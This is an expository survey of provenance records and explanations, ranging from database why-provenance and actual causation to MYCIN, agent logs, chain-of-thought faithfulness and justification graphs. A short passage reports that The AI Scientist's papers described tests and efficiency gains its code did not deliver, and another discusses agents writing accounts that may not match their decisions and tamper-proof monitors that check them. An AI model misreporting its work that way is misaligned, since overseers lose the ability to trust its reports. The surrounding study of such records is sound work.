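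A record that stores every supporting set for an answer can be far too long for anyone to read. *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) proposes showing a few sets that differ from one another as much as possible. Exact methods were practical for up to three sets. A faster method, guaranteed to reach at least half the best possible diversity, usually took well under a second. The selected sets give a good overview of the support, but a reader cannot use them to predict the effect of every deletion.

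### Recomputing an output and predicting others

Outside databases, software often records a run as a graph of inputs, processing steps and results. In *Causality and the Semantics of Provenance*, Cheney (2010) asked how such a graph should relate to the program it describes. Cheney first treats the graph as a small program. If each processing step stands for a known function, anyone can feed values into the graph and calculate a result.

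Let *f* be the function that the original program computes, and let *G*ᵤ be the graph recorded when the program ran on input *u*. Cheney defines three properties:

- *Pointwise approximation.* For every input *u*, *G*ᵤ(*u*) = *f*(*u*). Each record recomputes the output of its own run.
- *Global approximation.* For every pair of inputs *u* and *v*, *G*ᵤ(*v*) = *f*(*v*). Each record recomputes the program's output on every input.
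- *Predictive power.* This is the relation that holds between *u* and *v* whenever *G*ᵤ(*v*) = *f*(*v*). For a single record, it comes down to the set of inputs on which the record gives the right output.

Pointwise approximation is easy to achieve. Cheney points out that a record could consist of the output alone. Such a record would reproduce the output of its own run perfectly but would not show how that output depends on the inputs.

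Global approximation is much more demanding, and sometimes impossible. For example, no single graph limited to a fixed number of additions and multiplications can calculate the factorial of every whole number. Global approximation becomes trivial, however, if the graph may contain any function, because the record can then be "apply *f*".

The majority function shows how these properties come apart. It takes three bits, each 0 or 1, and returns whichever value occurs at least twice. Suppose a program computes it on the input (1,1,0) and returns 1. Each of the following records is correct for that run:

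| Record | Correct on | Wrong on |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 | 4 of 8 inputs | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) |
| The output is the first bit | 6 of 8 | (0,1,1), (1,0,0) |
| The output is 1 if the first and second bits are both 1, otherwise 0 | 6 of 8 | (0,1,1), (1,0,1) |
| Apply the majority function | 8 of 8 | none |

The two records that are correct on six inputs fail on different ones, so neither has more predictive power in Cheney's sense, which requires the set of inputs where one record is correct to contain the other's. The count also gives all eight inputs equal weight. If (1,0,1) made up most of a system's real inputs, the record that names the first and second bits would usually be wrong.

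The record "apply the majority function" lets anyone who can apply that function predict every output, but it explains the least. Such a reader learns nothing from it about how the program arrived at this output, and a reader who does not know the function learns only its name. The record that names the first and second bits predicts less but is more informative about this run because, with the third bit at 0, the output could be 1 only if both of those bits were 1.

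### Different steps with the same outputs

Even a detailed record that predicts every output may describe the wrong steps. Here are two programs for the majority function:

- The counting program adds up the three bits, stores the total, and returns 1 if the total is at least 2.
- The comparing program checks whether the first two bits are equal and stores the result. If they are equal it returns the first bit, and otherwise it returns the third.

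The programs agree on all eight inputs, so no test that changes only the inputs and looks at the output can tell them apart. A record that described counting would be a global approximation of the comparing program.

Intervening on the intermediate values does distinguish the two programs. If both run on (1,0,1), and the third bit is then changed to 0 while the value stored in the first step is held fixed, the counting program still has a total of 2 and returns 1. The comparing program still has "not equal" stored, so it returns the new third bit, 0. A prediction based on a record of counting would therefore be wrong for the comparing program. Neural networks can also contain competing circuits for the same task, so a similar ambiguity can arise inside a model.

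To cover such cases, Cheney extends the definitions to programs whose intermediate values an investigator can change. A record is then a *local approximation* if, for the input of its own run, it correctly predicts every value after any intervention on the intermediate variables. For example, a program that sets *Y* = *X* + 1 and then *Z* = 2*Y* gets *Y* = 4 and *Z* = 8 on the input *X* = 3. A record that only lists these numbers is a pointwise approximation. It is not a local one, because if an investigator sets *Y* to 10, the program gives *Z* = 20 but the record still gives 8. A local approximation must also include the relation between *Y* and *Z*.

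A local approximation may not work for other inputs. In Cheney's example, a program takes an input *u* and calculates (*x* + *y*) to the power *u*, where *x* and *y* are values that an investigator may change. Records may use only addition and multiplication, so when *u* is 3, the record can be (*x* + *y*)(*x* + *y*)(*x* + *y*). This record is correct for any *x* and *y*, but wrong when *u* is 2.

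Of Cheney's properties, local approximation is closest to the faithfulness that a reader of a derivation record needs. It requires the record to be right about what the result of a single run depended on. This is demanding, because the record must remain correct under every possible intervention on the variables it mentions. An output with a list of sources does not contain enough information to be tested this way, which is one reason some writers claim that nobody can recover an agent's reasoning from its stored state.

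### Structural causal models and actual causes

Cheney's extended definitions rely on structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped to develop. Such a model has input variables, and every other variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. To intervene on a variable, an investigator replaces its equation with a constant and recalculates every variable that depends on it. The counting and comparing programs are both small structural causal models.

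Joseph Halpern and Pearl used these models to define an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the definition, which has three conditions. First, the proposed cause and the outcome both occurred. Second, the outcome would not have occurred if the cause had taken some other value, possibly with other variables held at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the proposed cause meets the first two conditions.

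The clause about holding other variables fixed deals with backup causes. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's never hits. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so removing only her throw does not change the outcome. But if one removes her throw while still keeping Billy's rock from hitting, the bottle does not break. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause. The same reasoning would identify the right fuse in a kitchen with an emergency lamp, provided the investigator kept the lamp off.

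In the majority example at (1,1,0), the first and second bits are actual causes of the output 1, since changing either one changes the output. The third bit is not a cause. The record that names the first and second bits therefore identifies exactly the causes of this output, although it is wrong for two other three-bit inputs. The record "Apply the majority function" is right for all eight inputs but does not identify which bits caused this output.

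When an answer is overdetermined, which rows count as its causes depends on the version of the definition used. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) count a row as an actual cause if some other rows can be removed so that the answer remains but would disappear if that row were removed too. In the flight database, *a*, *b* and *c* each qualify. For instance, once *c* is removed, Oslo depends on *a*. Under Woydt and colleagues' version, *c* must stay in the database unless it is part of the proposed cause, so *a* alone does not qualify, but *a* and *c* together do. A record that lists "causes" is therefore ambiguous unless its designers state which definition they use.

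### Reading causes off a provenance graph

Cheney compared the Halpern–Pearl definition with the Open Provenance Model, a draft standard for exchanging provenance graphs. Its graphs link each step to the data it used and each result to the step that generated it. If a step used some data and generated a result, the standard's rules add a link showing that the result "was derived from" that data. The standard describes the links as causal, and users can follow them back through any number of steps.

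Cheney found these rules "complete, but unsound" as a way of finding actual causes. Every actual cause lies on a path leading to the result, but some things on those paths are not causes. One graph in the paper shows how to make a cake, with a mixing step that succeeds only if water, sugar, eggs, flour and butter are all present. If the eggs are missing and the cake fails, a path still leads from the flour to the failed cake, but the presence of the flour did not cause the failure, and removing it would not have prevented it.

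Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz had proved that deciding whether something is an actual cause is NP-hard, even if every variable is either true or false. The standard's rules always finish in polynomial time, so neither they nor any other polynomial-time rules can identify actual causes correctly in general unless P equals NP. Cheney concluded that the definitions and the rules are incompatible, but allowed that a different theory of causation might lead to a different conclusion. Woydt and colleagues report that checking a single proposed cause remains intractable in general under the later version of the definition.

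For a large class of database queries, however, one can determine the causes from the provenance. Meliou and colleagues proved this for conjunctive queries, which look for combinations of rows that meet all of a set of conditions. One lists the alternative derivations and deletes any that contains every row of a shorter one. Because these queries have a simple structure, the actual causes are exactly the rows in the remaining derivations. If the derivations are *c* and *cd*, for example, one deletes *cd*, so *d* is not a cause.

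Meliou and colleagues also rank the causes. A row's responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other rows one must remove before the answer depends on that row. They queried a film database for the genres of films directed by anyone named Burton, with Tim Burton in mind, and the answers included "Musical" and "Music". The derivations of these two genres involved 137 rows. For "Musical", the film *Sweeney Todd* and the directors David, Humphrey and Tim Burton shared the highest responsibility, 1/3. From the ranking, a user can see that the query matched several directors named Burton, which would be hard to see in the full list.

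Security analysts still treat paths in provenance graphs as causal. *vCause* (2026) describes how they use graphs of programs, files and network connections to trace the root causes of suspicious activity. Newer graphs add a node each time a file or program changes, so that analysts do not mistake a later event for the cause of an earlier one. This removes some false leads, but a program may still read a file without its later actions depending on the contents. These graphs are most reliable for ruling out causes. If a graph records every flow of information and contains no path from a file to the attack, the file was not a cause.

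### When a processing step is a neural network

Cheney's causal reading of provenance graphs applies "provided that we know how to interpret the processing steps as functions". A neural network with fixed weights computes a function if any random choices are counted as inputs, but people usually know that function only by running the network. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) points out that every provenance record stops at some level of detail, and that an arbitrary numerical program lacks the fixed algebraic structure of a database query. If the record treats a network as a single step, several of the guarantees above no longer hold.

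Pointwise approximation is still possible, because a system can always store the output. "Apply the network" also remains a global approximation, but only for someone who has the weights, the random choices and a compatible computer system. A customer who uses a model over the internet may have none of these, and the company may later replace the model.

The guarantee about deletions does not hold for language models. Suppose a model answers a question after reading pages *a*, *b* and *c*, and its record amounts to *ab* + *c*. For a database query, this polynomial would prove that the answer remains when *a* is removed. For the model, that is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires running the model without *a*. Checking every combination of three pages takes eight runs, but with twenty pages it takes more than a million. There may also be no correct polynomial, because removing a page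 that contradicts an answer can make the model start giving that answer, just as removing the salary of 20 makes 10 the highest.

One can only estimate a record's predictive power for a model that accepts any text, because nobody can test the record on every input, as one can for a three-bit function. A record that passes a thousand tests may fail on the next input, particularly if that input is unlike the ones tested.

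There is also no longer a general shortcut for finding actual causes. Meliou and colleagues' method needs the query's derivations, and Woydt and colleagues' method needs the equation for every variable. The second method is the first guaranteed to find all and only the actual causes in such a model, but Woydt and colleagues demonstrated it only on graphs of up to 15 nodes. In the worst case, the number of checks grows like 3 to the power of the number of variables that feed into the outcome. They note that an earlier method can work with black-box systems by sampling alternative values, but it may miss causes or report false ones.

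For learned models, a missing path in a provenance record is also weaker evidence that something was not a cause. If an agent's log is complete and contains no path from a document to the agent's answer, the agent did not read the document during that run. But the document may have been in the training data and influenced the answer through the weights. The record would have to cover training as well to rule that out.

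In principle, a much finer record could restore some of these guarantees. Running a network is a long series of arithmetic operations, each a known function. A graph of all of them would be a structural causal model and correctly predict the effect of changing any number inside the network. But it could contain billions of nodes, and none would be labelled with a statement like "the debt ratio is too high" or "the source gives 78 °C". To check a record made up of such statements, researchers must first find out which internal values, if any, correspond to them.

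## Case reports and surveys of records used as explanations

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. Its medical knowledge consisted of if–then rules written by the project's physicians and programmers. To identify an organism, MYCIN tried the rules with conclusions about the organism's identity. If a rule's conditions depended on an unknown fact, MYCIN made finding that fact a new goal and tried other rules or asked the physician.

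### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN kept a record of each consultation as it ran. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe this record in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as a tree of goals. Under each goal, the program stored any question it had asked the user and the rules it had tried, noting which rules succeeded and why the others failed.

The physician could explore this record with two commands. Typing WHY when the program asked a question displayed the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had established a fact.

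In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints Rule 37, which helps determine the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions, on the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, already hold. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives evidence with a weight of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY shows that the program needs the category to identify the organism. The HOW command shows how the program established a condition. For the use of oxygen it cites Rule 27, and for the staining it prints "You said so".

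This record is faithful because MYCIN reached its conclusions by running the rules that the record lists. Removing Rule 37 would remove the evidence that the record attributes to it. However, the explanations also depended on routines that Scott and colleagues wrote by hand, one for each type of question, using their own knowledge of the software that ran the rules. The routines did not read that software's code, so the explanations could have become wrong if a programmer changed the software without updating the routines.

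The record also did little to explain the order of events. Clancey (1982) points out in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so whether it asked about alcoholism before steroids could depend solely on two rule numbers. The order of conditions within a rule was less arbitrary. One rule checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial because its author had listed the conditions in that order, but the program did not include the author's reason.

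### The tetracycline rule

Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students using MYCIN's rules. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." If MYCIN withholds the drug from a six-year-old, the trace can show that this rule fired but not why the rule is right, because MYCIN's rules don't mention that tetracycline is deposited in developing bones or that it permanently blackens the teeth.

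The trace fully explains why the program withheld tetracycline, since the program used no facts about teeth. The student is asking for a justification of the rule. Adding the facts about teeth would make the record more useful and more convincing, but no more faithful, because MYCIN would withhold the drug even if those facts were false. A chain of thought can have the opposite fault of giving good medical reasons without showing what produced the answer.

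Clancey doubted that MYCIN's builders had simply failed to record steps the physicians had in mind. When he and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. A justification can also be useful even if it is false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

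A justification also has no obvious stopping point. One can always ask how the drug gets into the bones, and the answers soon lead to the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey thought an explanation was satisfying once it reached a pattern the listener already knew, such as a drug causing an undesirable change in the body. He reported a program that applied this idea to 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It restated each patient finding as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms.

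Eleven years later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, called such justifications design rationales, which people use to improve a model over time, and wrote that "any number of rationalizations for or against a representation are possible" as circumstances change. The project had treated them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Someone can write a design rationale long after the rule was created. Clancey was still puzzling over the tetracycline rule in an essay of April 1975, when the rule was already in the program. His eventual explanation could help a colleague decide whether to keep the rule, but it was not evidence of what the rule's author had been thinking.

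A system that writes programs can record the reasons for each design choice as it makes it. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) describes XPLAIN, which wrote advisory programs automatically. Its users supplied facts about a field and general methods for solving problems in it. XPLAIN refined these step by step into a finished program and recorded each refinement. If it had derived the tetracycline rule from a fact about teeth, its record would have faithfully explained how the rule got into the program. This was possible because an explicit procedure produced every rule. Training a neural network leaves no comparable record of the facts behind each part of the result.

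### Explanations rebuilt for the reader

Users of systems like MYCIN complained that traces were hard to read. Southwick notes that the traces included rules programmers had added only for bookkeeping or speed, and that a novice got the same explanation as the system's designer. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson argued that traces suited engineers maintaining a system far better than the people using it. They proposed making explanation a separate problem-solving process that could substantially reorganise the original reasoning and add other knowledge of the subject.

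Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the system's line of reasoning from its line of explanation. The explanation process takes some elements of the reasoning and reconstructs "plausible connections" between them. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation can present a simpler one.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the user wants explained. Suppose a program diagnoses a clogged fuel filter by comparing a car with thousands of past repairs, and then explains that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor. Wick would call this a world explanation, because it is about the car. A decision explanation would describe the steps behind the diagnosis. The driver may need only the world explanation, but a mechanic who wants to know whether the program would have blamed the filter in an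 older car needs the decision explanation. Participants at a 1993 workshop that Wick summarises similarly found a system's actual problem-solving method useful mainly for answering "what if" and "why not" questions, although they thought reconstruction could serve some users for these questions too.

Wick defends reconstruction partly by comparing it to what human experts do. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from sources such as textbooks. He suggests that this freedom to reconstruct may be one reason human explanations are so good. It is also a reason they can be inaccurate, as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments had shown. His stronger argument is that a system that tries to justify a rule it has learned may discover exceptions to it, and that support from several independent methods can reasonably raise confidence in a hypothesis. These are ways of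 checking a conclusion that don't require the explanation to be faithful.

In these systems the original trace still existed, so an engineer could compare it with the reconstructed version. A user who asks a language model to explain an answer usually gets only the reconstruction.

### What an agent's log contains

Agents built on language models do leave a trace, though of a different kind. Suppose an agent has to find the price of a train ticket in euros. It opens a web page that lists the price as 50 Swiss francs, sends that figure to a currency converter and writes an answer. Its log can contain the instructions, the text of the page, the call to the converter with its inputs and result, the time of each event, and the answer.

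Wang and colleagues define nine kinds of link for turning such a log into a provenance graph. The software can record some of them directly, such as which data a call used or which result it generated. Someone has to compare the page with the answer to establish that the page supports it. Establishing that the answer depended on the page requires evidence from outside the log, for example from running the agent again without the page. Wang and colleagues therefore classify every "depends on" link as an inference. They also don't count order in time alone as a link, because an agent may open ten pages before answering and rely on only one.

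The same limit applies to blaming one agent when several work together and the result is wrong. The log can show that the agent sent a mistaken message, but not that the result would have been right without it.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that logs also don't show why a research claim is correct. Logs record what a system ran, but they usually contain no link from each claim to the passage or result that supports it. Rasheed and colleagues want research agents to store these links, including links to conflicting evidence, and to check them while writing. This would make reports much easier to verify, and audits of citations already test links of this kind. But an agent could attach excellent evidence to a claim it had made for another reason, so the links would not establish why it made the claim.

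Even so, an ordinary log can expose a false account of what an agent did. Rasheed and colleagues draw on an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The plan for one project was to use cross-validation, which tests a model on different portions of the data, and to try several settings for the number of portions. After later changes, the code effectively tested only one setting, but the paper still described the broader test. In another project, the system set out to reduce the computation needed for training. Its method improved accuracy but used more computation, and the paper still reported improved efficiency. A reader with the code and results could catch both errors without knowing the model's reasons.

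### Capturing reasons during the run

Some engineers want the log to contain the reasons as well. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that one cannot in general faithfully reconstruct an agent's reasoning from its stored state and must capture it during the run. In their running example, an agent investigates faults in a company's databases. One ticket reports that users cannot connect. At the second step, the agent checks the listeners, the programs that accept connections, and finds that one has stopped.

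Vispute and Kadam imagine two runs in which an agent checks the listeners. In the first, it does so because it plans to work through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the second, because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The tool calls and the stored state are identical, they write, and only the intent differs.

This objection works against logs that contain only actions and results. It is weaker against the fuller record that Vispute and Kadam themselves define, which includes the whole message history and the full text of every model response. A typical language model carries only text from one call to the next, and a network with fixed weights computes the same internal values whenever it processes the same text. If two runs of the same model had identical histories, including every word the model wrote, they could not have arrived at the listener check by different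 computations. The difference between the two runs must therefore lie in something the log left out, such as hidden reasoning or different instructions.

Vispute and Kadam's formal claim is narrower than the example suggests. They say that nobody can in general extract the reasons afterwards in a stable, standard form that allows comparison across many runs, not that recovering them is logically impossible. This is a reasonable practical point, because a model may word its plan differently each time or not state it at all, and a company with thousands of investigations cannot easily search such text for every case in which the agent changed its plan.

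The proposed solution is the Agent Execution Record. At each step the agent fills in an intent (why it chose the action), an observation (what it concluded from the result) and an inference (how this changes its strategy). It also records each version of its plan. For the first step of the database investigation, the intent is to rule out a network fault by checking that a network name resolves correctly.

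Capturing this text during the run shows when the agent wrote it, but the text is still the agent's own report. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent may compose a coherent story that does not match its actual decision process, or fill the fields with plausible but empty statements. They reply that doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are also self-reported and still form the basis of audits. This comparison is a reason to keep the records, but it does not show that they describe the agent's decision process accurately.

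Timing matters in one respect, because only an intent written before the action can influence it. Vispute and Kadam say that requests for structured reasoning often improve a model's responses, so an agent that has to state its intent before acting may behave differently from one that does not.

Three monitors that the agent cannot switch off record what it does during a run. One copies every message to and from the agent's tools, another logs each command it runs, and the third records changes to files. After the run, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's account and calculates a score between 0 and 1. The comparison can reveal actions that the agent invented or left out, as well as false details, such as a claim to have searched the Montreal region when the request named Ashburn.

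As Vispute and Kadam concede, the monitors verify the agent's actions, but the stated intent remains the agent's own framing. If the two runs they imagine swapped stated intents, so that the run with the layer-by-layer plan cited the error message and the other cited the plan, both scores would stay the same, because the agent checked the listeners in both runs.

The structured record is more useful for finding mistakes in the reasoning as written. In the database example, the agent rejects the hypothesis of a split network because its first step found all nodes reachable. But that step only looked up the addresses behind a name, which does not show whether the machines at those addresses are reachable. A reader can spot the error because the record ties the rejected hypothesis to a particular step. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate the stated intents of 50 randomly chosen steps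 but have not yet reported results.

### Reproducing results, tracing errors and assigning responsibility

Many uses of provenance do not require knowing why an agent acted as it did. When an agent deletes the wrong file, an investigator needs the command, the account that ran it and the instructions behind it. Vispute and Kadam's record includes the chain of people and systems that gave the agent its authority. Engineers can also use the record to replay old investigations with a new model and the original tool results, to see which conclusions change. Some agent memories use similar links to retract conclusions when a source turns out to be wrong.

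For accountability, the record must also be safe from tampering. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signed or tamper-evident logs in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed. This is a serious weakness if the company under investigation keeps the only copy of the record.

Kalo, Guha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* that explanations should cover a whole system, including its data sources and how people prepared the data. Bias can enter at any of these stages, and an explanation limited to the model's input features would miss it. They built a chatbot that answers questions about categories learned by a neural system, such as "Oscar-winning actor", and gave it the provenance of each category. In tests with six simulated types of user, a language model gave the chatbot's answers average scores between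 4.2 and 5 out of 5 for correctness and fidelity. These scores measured whether the answers were accurate and stayed true to the question and context. A chatbot could score well by accurately repeating that a certain program had learned the category from certain examples, without explaining why the program arrived at it.

Software engineers may have to show that a model meets an interpretability requirement, but they have no agreed way to measure interpretability. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing the requirement with a list of items to save, such as the training data and the steps used to prepare it. The model passes if everything on the list has been saved.

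Vonderhaar and colleagues tried this on two models. The first was a linear regression, which predicts a number by fitting a straight line to the data. They followed the saved record in a spreadsheet, removing empty entries and rescaling the data, and obtained the same line. The second was a classifier that predicted whether a person had a high income. Nobody could simulate it from the record, so they also saved counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the inputs that would change the prediction. They used these to map roughly which combinations of age, education and working hours led to a prediction of high income.

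Both models passed, but for different reasons. The line is the regression model's entire mechanism, so anyone who has it can calculate every prediction. For the classifier, most of the insight came from the counterfactuals, which someone had to obtain by testing the model. Storing them in a provenance file made them easier to find and check, but no one could have worked them out from the rest of the file. Vonderhaar and colleagues define interpretability as insight into patterns in the data and leave insight into the model's workings for future research. Their method therefore verifies that engineers saved the materials for an interpretation. This is worth requiring, but a model can pass while its mechanism remains unknown.

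### A survey of 1,000 papers

Barez and colleagues studied how often researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation of a model. They surveyed the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sorted the papers into five levels based on selected excerpts, and papers with no interpretability vocabulary went straight to the lowest level. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to identify which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought do not reflect the model's computation.

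| Level | Role of chain of thought in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | No claim about interpretability, or a passing mention | 63.1% |
| 2 | Shown to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | Part of the method relies on it as an account of the model's process | 18.6% |
| 4 | A claim about safety or deployment relies on it | 3.1% |

The top two levels together contain 21.7% of the papers. They would include, for instance, a paper whose method diagnosed a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robotics (14 of 37), while in law and finance it was about the same as overall (3 of 13). These groups are small, although Barez and colleagues checked them further, both automatically and manually.

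Some of the medical papers describe systems that take a scan and produce a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons based on clinical guidelines. A physician can compare those reasons with the guidelines, much as Clancey's students wanted to do with MYCIN's rules. But unlike MYCIN's trace, which showed which rules had produced the advice, a chain of thought isn't guaranteed to show what produced the diagnosis.

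The 21.7% figure is probably too high as a count of explicit claims. A human annotator classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The annotator and GPT-4o agreed to within one level on 80% of them, but this counts a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as agreement, even though that boundary determines which papers are included in the 21.7%. GPT-4o put 10 papers in the top two levels that the annotator placed lower. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 papers in those levels, and the annotator would have confirmed only about 12. The true share could then be closer to one in eight, plus any papers GPT-4o missed, a number that Barez and colleagues do not report. They explain that most of the disputed papers used chains of thought inside a method, for example as a training signal, without explicitly claiming that the text explained the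 model.

A second count covered 276 papers that made interpretability a central goal. Of these, 165 did not use chain of thought, 81 used it as one component of their method, and 20 relied on it as the means of interpretation. Researchers who specialise in interpretability therefore seem less likely to rely heavily on chain of thought as an explanation than those who use the technique for other purposes.

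The 1,000 papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. The monthly share of papers in the top two levels did not decline over that period, but the survey cannot show whether researchers have become more cautious since then.

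## Justification graphs built from a language model's own statements

A chain of thought is free text, so a program cannot easily tell which conclusions to withdraw when a statement in it turns out to be wrong. A justification graph explicitly records which conclusions depend on which statements. In the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, the graph also determined which statements the program accepted. Since 2022, researchers have built similar graphs from statements written by language models, but these models already tend to accept or reject a statement regardless of what the graph contains.

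### Relabelling in a truth maintenance system

*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a program that labels every node IN or OUT. A node is IN if the program currently has a valid reason to believe the node's statement, and OUT if it has none. OUT does not mean false. If the program has no information about tomorrow's weather, "it will rain" and "it will not rain" are both OUT.

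A node may have several justifications but needs only one valid one to be IN. If a justification requires nothing else to be IN or OUT, it is always valid, and the node it supports is a premise. If a justification requires some node to be OUT, the node it supports is an assumption, which the program keeps only while it lacks a certain piece of knowledge.

Suppose a travel-planning program holds these four statements:

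| Node | Justifications | Label at first | Label without A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The bridge is closed | Premise | IN | OUT |
| B. Bus drivers are on strike | Premise | IN | IN |
| C. Cars must take the ferry | A | IN | OUT |
| D. The number 12 bus is not running | A alone, or B alone | IN | IN |

The council then withdraws its notice about the bridge. The program removes A's justification, labels A OUT, and follows the links forward to the nodes that A supported. C has no other justification, so it becomes OUT, and the program would next check anything that depended on C. D loses one justification but stays IN because of the strike. Labeling C OUT does not mean that C is false, since cars might have to take the ferry for a reason that isn't in the program's records.

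The program must also prevent two nodes from staying IN only because they support each other. In Doyle's example, *x* + *y* = 4 and *x* = 1 justify *y* = 3, while *x* + *y* = 4 and *y* = 3 justify *x* = 1. If the program loses its independent reasons for both *x* = 1 and *y* = 3, checking each justification separately would leave both IN. Doyle's program therefore marks a node IN only if its support goes back to premises or assumptions without a loop.

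The field that grew out of this work calls the removal of a belief "contraction". *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) argues that the early programs still offer lessons for people who build agents. The theory that later came to dominate the field sets out principles for changing beliefs rationally, but computing those changes exactly can take too long when there are many beliefs.

A program like this holds its belief in C only in the graph, so if it uses the graph to explain its beliefs to a user, as Doyle suggested, the explanation is faithful.

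### Asking the model what it believes

A language model can also store a belief in its weights, outside the graph. If someone deletes "copper is magnetic" from the graph, the model may still answer "yes" when asked whether copper is magnetic. The graph's links are also less reliable, because the same model writes the reasons and judges whether they are good enough.

In *Entailer*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write premises for a statement, score from 0 to 1 whether a statement is true, and score whether premises imply a conclusion. They count the model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true.

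Given a multiple-choice question, Entailer turns each option into a statement and has a language model generate premises that would imply it. For "A paperclip is made of metal", these might be "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". The proof's score is the product of the scores for the two premises and for the implication. If these are 0.995, 0.990 and 0.998, the proof scores about 0.983. The system then tries to prove each premise in the same way, up to three steps deep. It keeps a proof of a premise only if the proof scores higher than the score the model gives that premise directly. It picks the option with the highest-scoring proof.

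The scoring is necessary because the model will write premises for almost any claim. An early version supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs by stating that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

On two sets of questions, Entailer's best version answered 75.2% and 75.4% correctly. When the same model scored each option directly, it got 75.2% and 74.1%. Six annotators also compared 100 of Entailer's one-step proofs with explanations from an earlier system, Macaw. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of the proofs, against 34% of Macaw's explanations.

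Entailer and the direct answers were about equally accurate, but they differed on roughly a fifth of the 500 questions in the first set. On 51 questions, the direct answer was right and Entailer was wrong. Since their accuracy was similar, there must have been about as many questions where only Entailer was right. Where the two differ, the proof cannot explain the model's direct answer, because it supports a different one.

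Tafjord and colleagues call a chain faithful if the answer follows from it. By that definition, any valid chain is faithful, whatever caused the answer. They also argue that the proof causally explains the choice because the system always picks the option with the best proof. This is correct for Entailer as a whole, but only because of that selection rule. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that chose the most confident answer, whether the confidence came from a proof or direct scoring. It chose an option that did not have the best proof on 16.8% of the first set of questions and 14.2% of the second.

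The chains were not always valid either. Tafjord and colleagues attributed 47% of the 51 errors to faulty reasoning. In one proof, the conclusion that new leaves begin to grow in the fall rested on the premises that old leaves begin to fall then and that new leaves begin to grow. The model had approved this step, so its approval did not guarantee validity.

### When a solver overrules the model

A model's answers can also contradict one another. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, tried to repair such contradictions with REFLEX, a system that adds a constraint solver to Entailer's model. For each question, REFLEX builds a "belief graph" that averages more than 350 nodes. The model writes premises for each option, then premises for those premises, and so on, while a separate tool adds the negation of each statement. The model then labels every statement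 true or false and gives its confidence.

The graph also contains rules. If the model classifies some premises as implying a conclusion, accepting the premises should mean accepting the conclusion. A statement and its negation should not both be true, and one option should be correct. Changing one of the model's labels adds a penalty based on the model's confidence in that label, and breaking a rule also adds a penalty. The solver finds the set of labels with the lowest total penalty.

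In one example, the model rated as true that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice will leave a puddle. But it rated that conclusion as false. Suppose its confidence was 0.95 and 0.90 in the two premises, 0.85 in the rule and 0.60 in the conclusion being false. If nothing else in the graph mattered, the repair that overrides the least confidence would be to change the conclusion to true. The solver did make this change, which gave the right answer.

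Kassner and colleagues measured consistency as the share of rules with accepted premises that also have accepted conclusions. Across three sets of questions, the solver raised consistency from 85.7–88.2% to 95.9–96.6%. Accuracy hardly changed, with differences from −0.2 to +1.0 percentage points.

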